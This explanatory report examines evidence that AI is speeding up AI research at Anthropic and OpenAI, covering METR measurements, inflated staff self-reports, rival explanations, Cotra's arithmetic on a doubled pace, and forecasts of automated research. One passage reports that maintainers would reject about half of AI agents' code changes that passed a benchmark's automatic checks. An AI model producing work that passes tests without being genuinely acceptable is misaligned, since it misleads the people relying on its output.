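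OpenAI published similar measurements in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers now write code faster and run more experiments, but OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than coding and experimentation have, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

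*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work. If a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a day of a person's, OpenAI would have four times as much research labour as it would without agents. By the formula Tadepalli takes from Greenblatt, that would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast. But a day an agent spends on well-defined tasks is probably worth less than a day a researcher spends deciding what to do, so the real effect is likely smaller.

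OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers research inputs, such as spending on agents relative to labour costs, and outputs, such as experiments and OpenAI's own capabilities index. If every leading company published such an index, outsiders could check whether Anthropic's speed-up was unusual.

### Why self-reports run high

In informal October polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff used emoji to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average estimate was about 12-fold, which METR considered very loose evidence. An engineer who finishes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day will feel much faster, but may still have to wait a week for the result.

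People also report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to think even these estimates are too high.

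Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what an earlier fourfold productivity figure from Anthropic's staff could mean. (Mythos is a line of Anthropic models above Opus.) Taken literally, the figure means that AI helps the company as much as having its technical staff do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The writer considered this very unlikely, but would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

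METR had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for similar reasons when it reviewed the company's February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Counting discoveries would avoid this problem. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a METR note published on 14 August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. An earlier note covered a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and separated improvements made by people from those made by agents. Such records are harder to inflate than opinions about one's own productivity.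 But companies keep many of their best methods secret, so public records could miss a speed-up in AI research itself. The August note also came too early to include OpenAI's proof about fluid flow or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

The most serious alternative is that Anthropic has only now had the speed-up that OpenAI had in 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index started rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models sped up by about as much, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and no one has seen the best scores speed up twice.

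Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it studied, which it attributed to reasoning models. Nobody attributes the 2024 speed-up to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to cause it, and OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate afterwards. Progress can therefore speed up lastingly without AI doing research.

METR's account is partly compatible with this, since METR also thinks other causes were important in late 2025. The two accounts differ on what has kept the pace high since then. METR could check for a shift towards reinforcement learning because it saw how much computing power Anthropic used for each kind of training. Readers can't make that check, and METR's report redacts one researcher's preferred explanation, identifying it only as a non-AI factor.

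A single large improvement could also make the trend look steeper than it is. Mythos Preview scored far higher than earlier models, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may have been temporary if Anthropic used an unusual amount of computing power to train it. METR's data on newer, unreleased models make a jump alone less likely. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's graph under several assumptions and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace, though the errors are large enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

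These measurements all concern tasks that somebody can grade. A model can pass a test without producing work that people would accept. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic checks. The gap may be even wider in research, since Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the real tasks AI reliably completes inside OpenAI and Google are less than one-thirtieth as long as forecasts from benchmark scores imply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

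### What a doubled pace would imply

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

First, models improve through both better algorithms and larger training runs. If the two used to contribute equally and training runs keep growing at their old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If algorithms contributed two thirds of the progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

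Second, finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and the number of chips for experiments follows its old trend, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A speed-up of two to three times would therefore take four to nine times as much labour.

Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the increase in labour may need to be about tenfold, as if everyone at Anthropic worked ten days for each day that passed.

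The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold one that staff reported in the polls. If the polls are wrong and AI only doubled research labour, as METR's survey suggests for technical workers more generally, then under the same assumptions algorithms would have improved 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would have been only 1.2 times as fast. Either AI helps Anthropic's researchers far more than it helps most technical workers, or something else, possibly extra chips for experiments, caused much of the acceleration.

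Sustaining a doubled pace would be more impressive than it sounds, as the third step also shows. In the standard equation, algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate only if research effort does too, and doubling the first rate requires doubling the second. If staff numbers grew 2.5-fold a year and accounted for all the research effort, effort would now have to grow 6.25-fold a year. To make up the difference, AI would have to make each researcher 2.5 times as productive as the year before, every year. Fast progress alone wouldn't show that this is happening, because a new training method can also keep progress fast for a long time, as OpenAI's experience after 2024 suggests.

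A doubled pace does not make the loop self-sustaining, whatever its cause. The trend METR fitted is about 29 AECI points a year. If AI multiplied labour by ten over 29 points, each point added about 8% to labour, and about 4% to research effort if experiments count as much as labour. That is too little if points on the two indexes are worth about the same. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a self-sustaining loop needs roughly 15% a point, and it would need 7% even if algorithmic efficiency had been rising tenfold a year.

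A doubled pace also does not show whether r is above 1. A burst of new labour speeds up research for a time even when r is 0.8, and Anthropic's staff and chips have continued to grow. Better evidence would be a pace that rose from twofold to threefold and fourfold without faster growth in staff or chips. Cotra thinks such compounding is a reasonable default expectation, and a simple extrapolation of it leads to superintelligence within a year. The public data cover only about a year of faster progress, which is too little to distinguish a steady new pace from one that is still rising.

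### Forecasts before and after November

Before these measurements, forecasters thought much faster AI progress was possible but unlikely. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting contests, how likely a threefold acceleration was. They defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

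Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. If it kept its old pace and had contributed half of past progress, software would have to improve five times as fast for overall progress to triple in speed. METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic is therefore far from what the forecasters had in mind, and it covers only well-specified tasks at one company.

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates were closer when they imagined AI outperforming people at open-ended, month-long research projects. In that scenario, the experts gave a threefold acceleration a 20.5% chance and the superforecasters gave it 18%. Better scores on day-long research tasks hardly changed the estimates, because many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that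 AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts' median estimates for extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. A gap remained even assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR calls the results only suggestive because there were just 18 participants, some of whom gave answers that differed by several orders of magnitude.

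METR's assessment in November 2026 led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years and said that on a naive reading it points to powerful AI much sooner than most outside researchers have projected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz changed his own expectations only slightly because he had already taken the companies' statements seriously. About six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

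The writer Benjamin Todd reached similar dates by extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, and automation could plausibly be almost complete by the end of that year. But the trend covers only a few months, and researchers probably began by giving Claude the work that was easiest to hand over.
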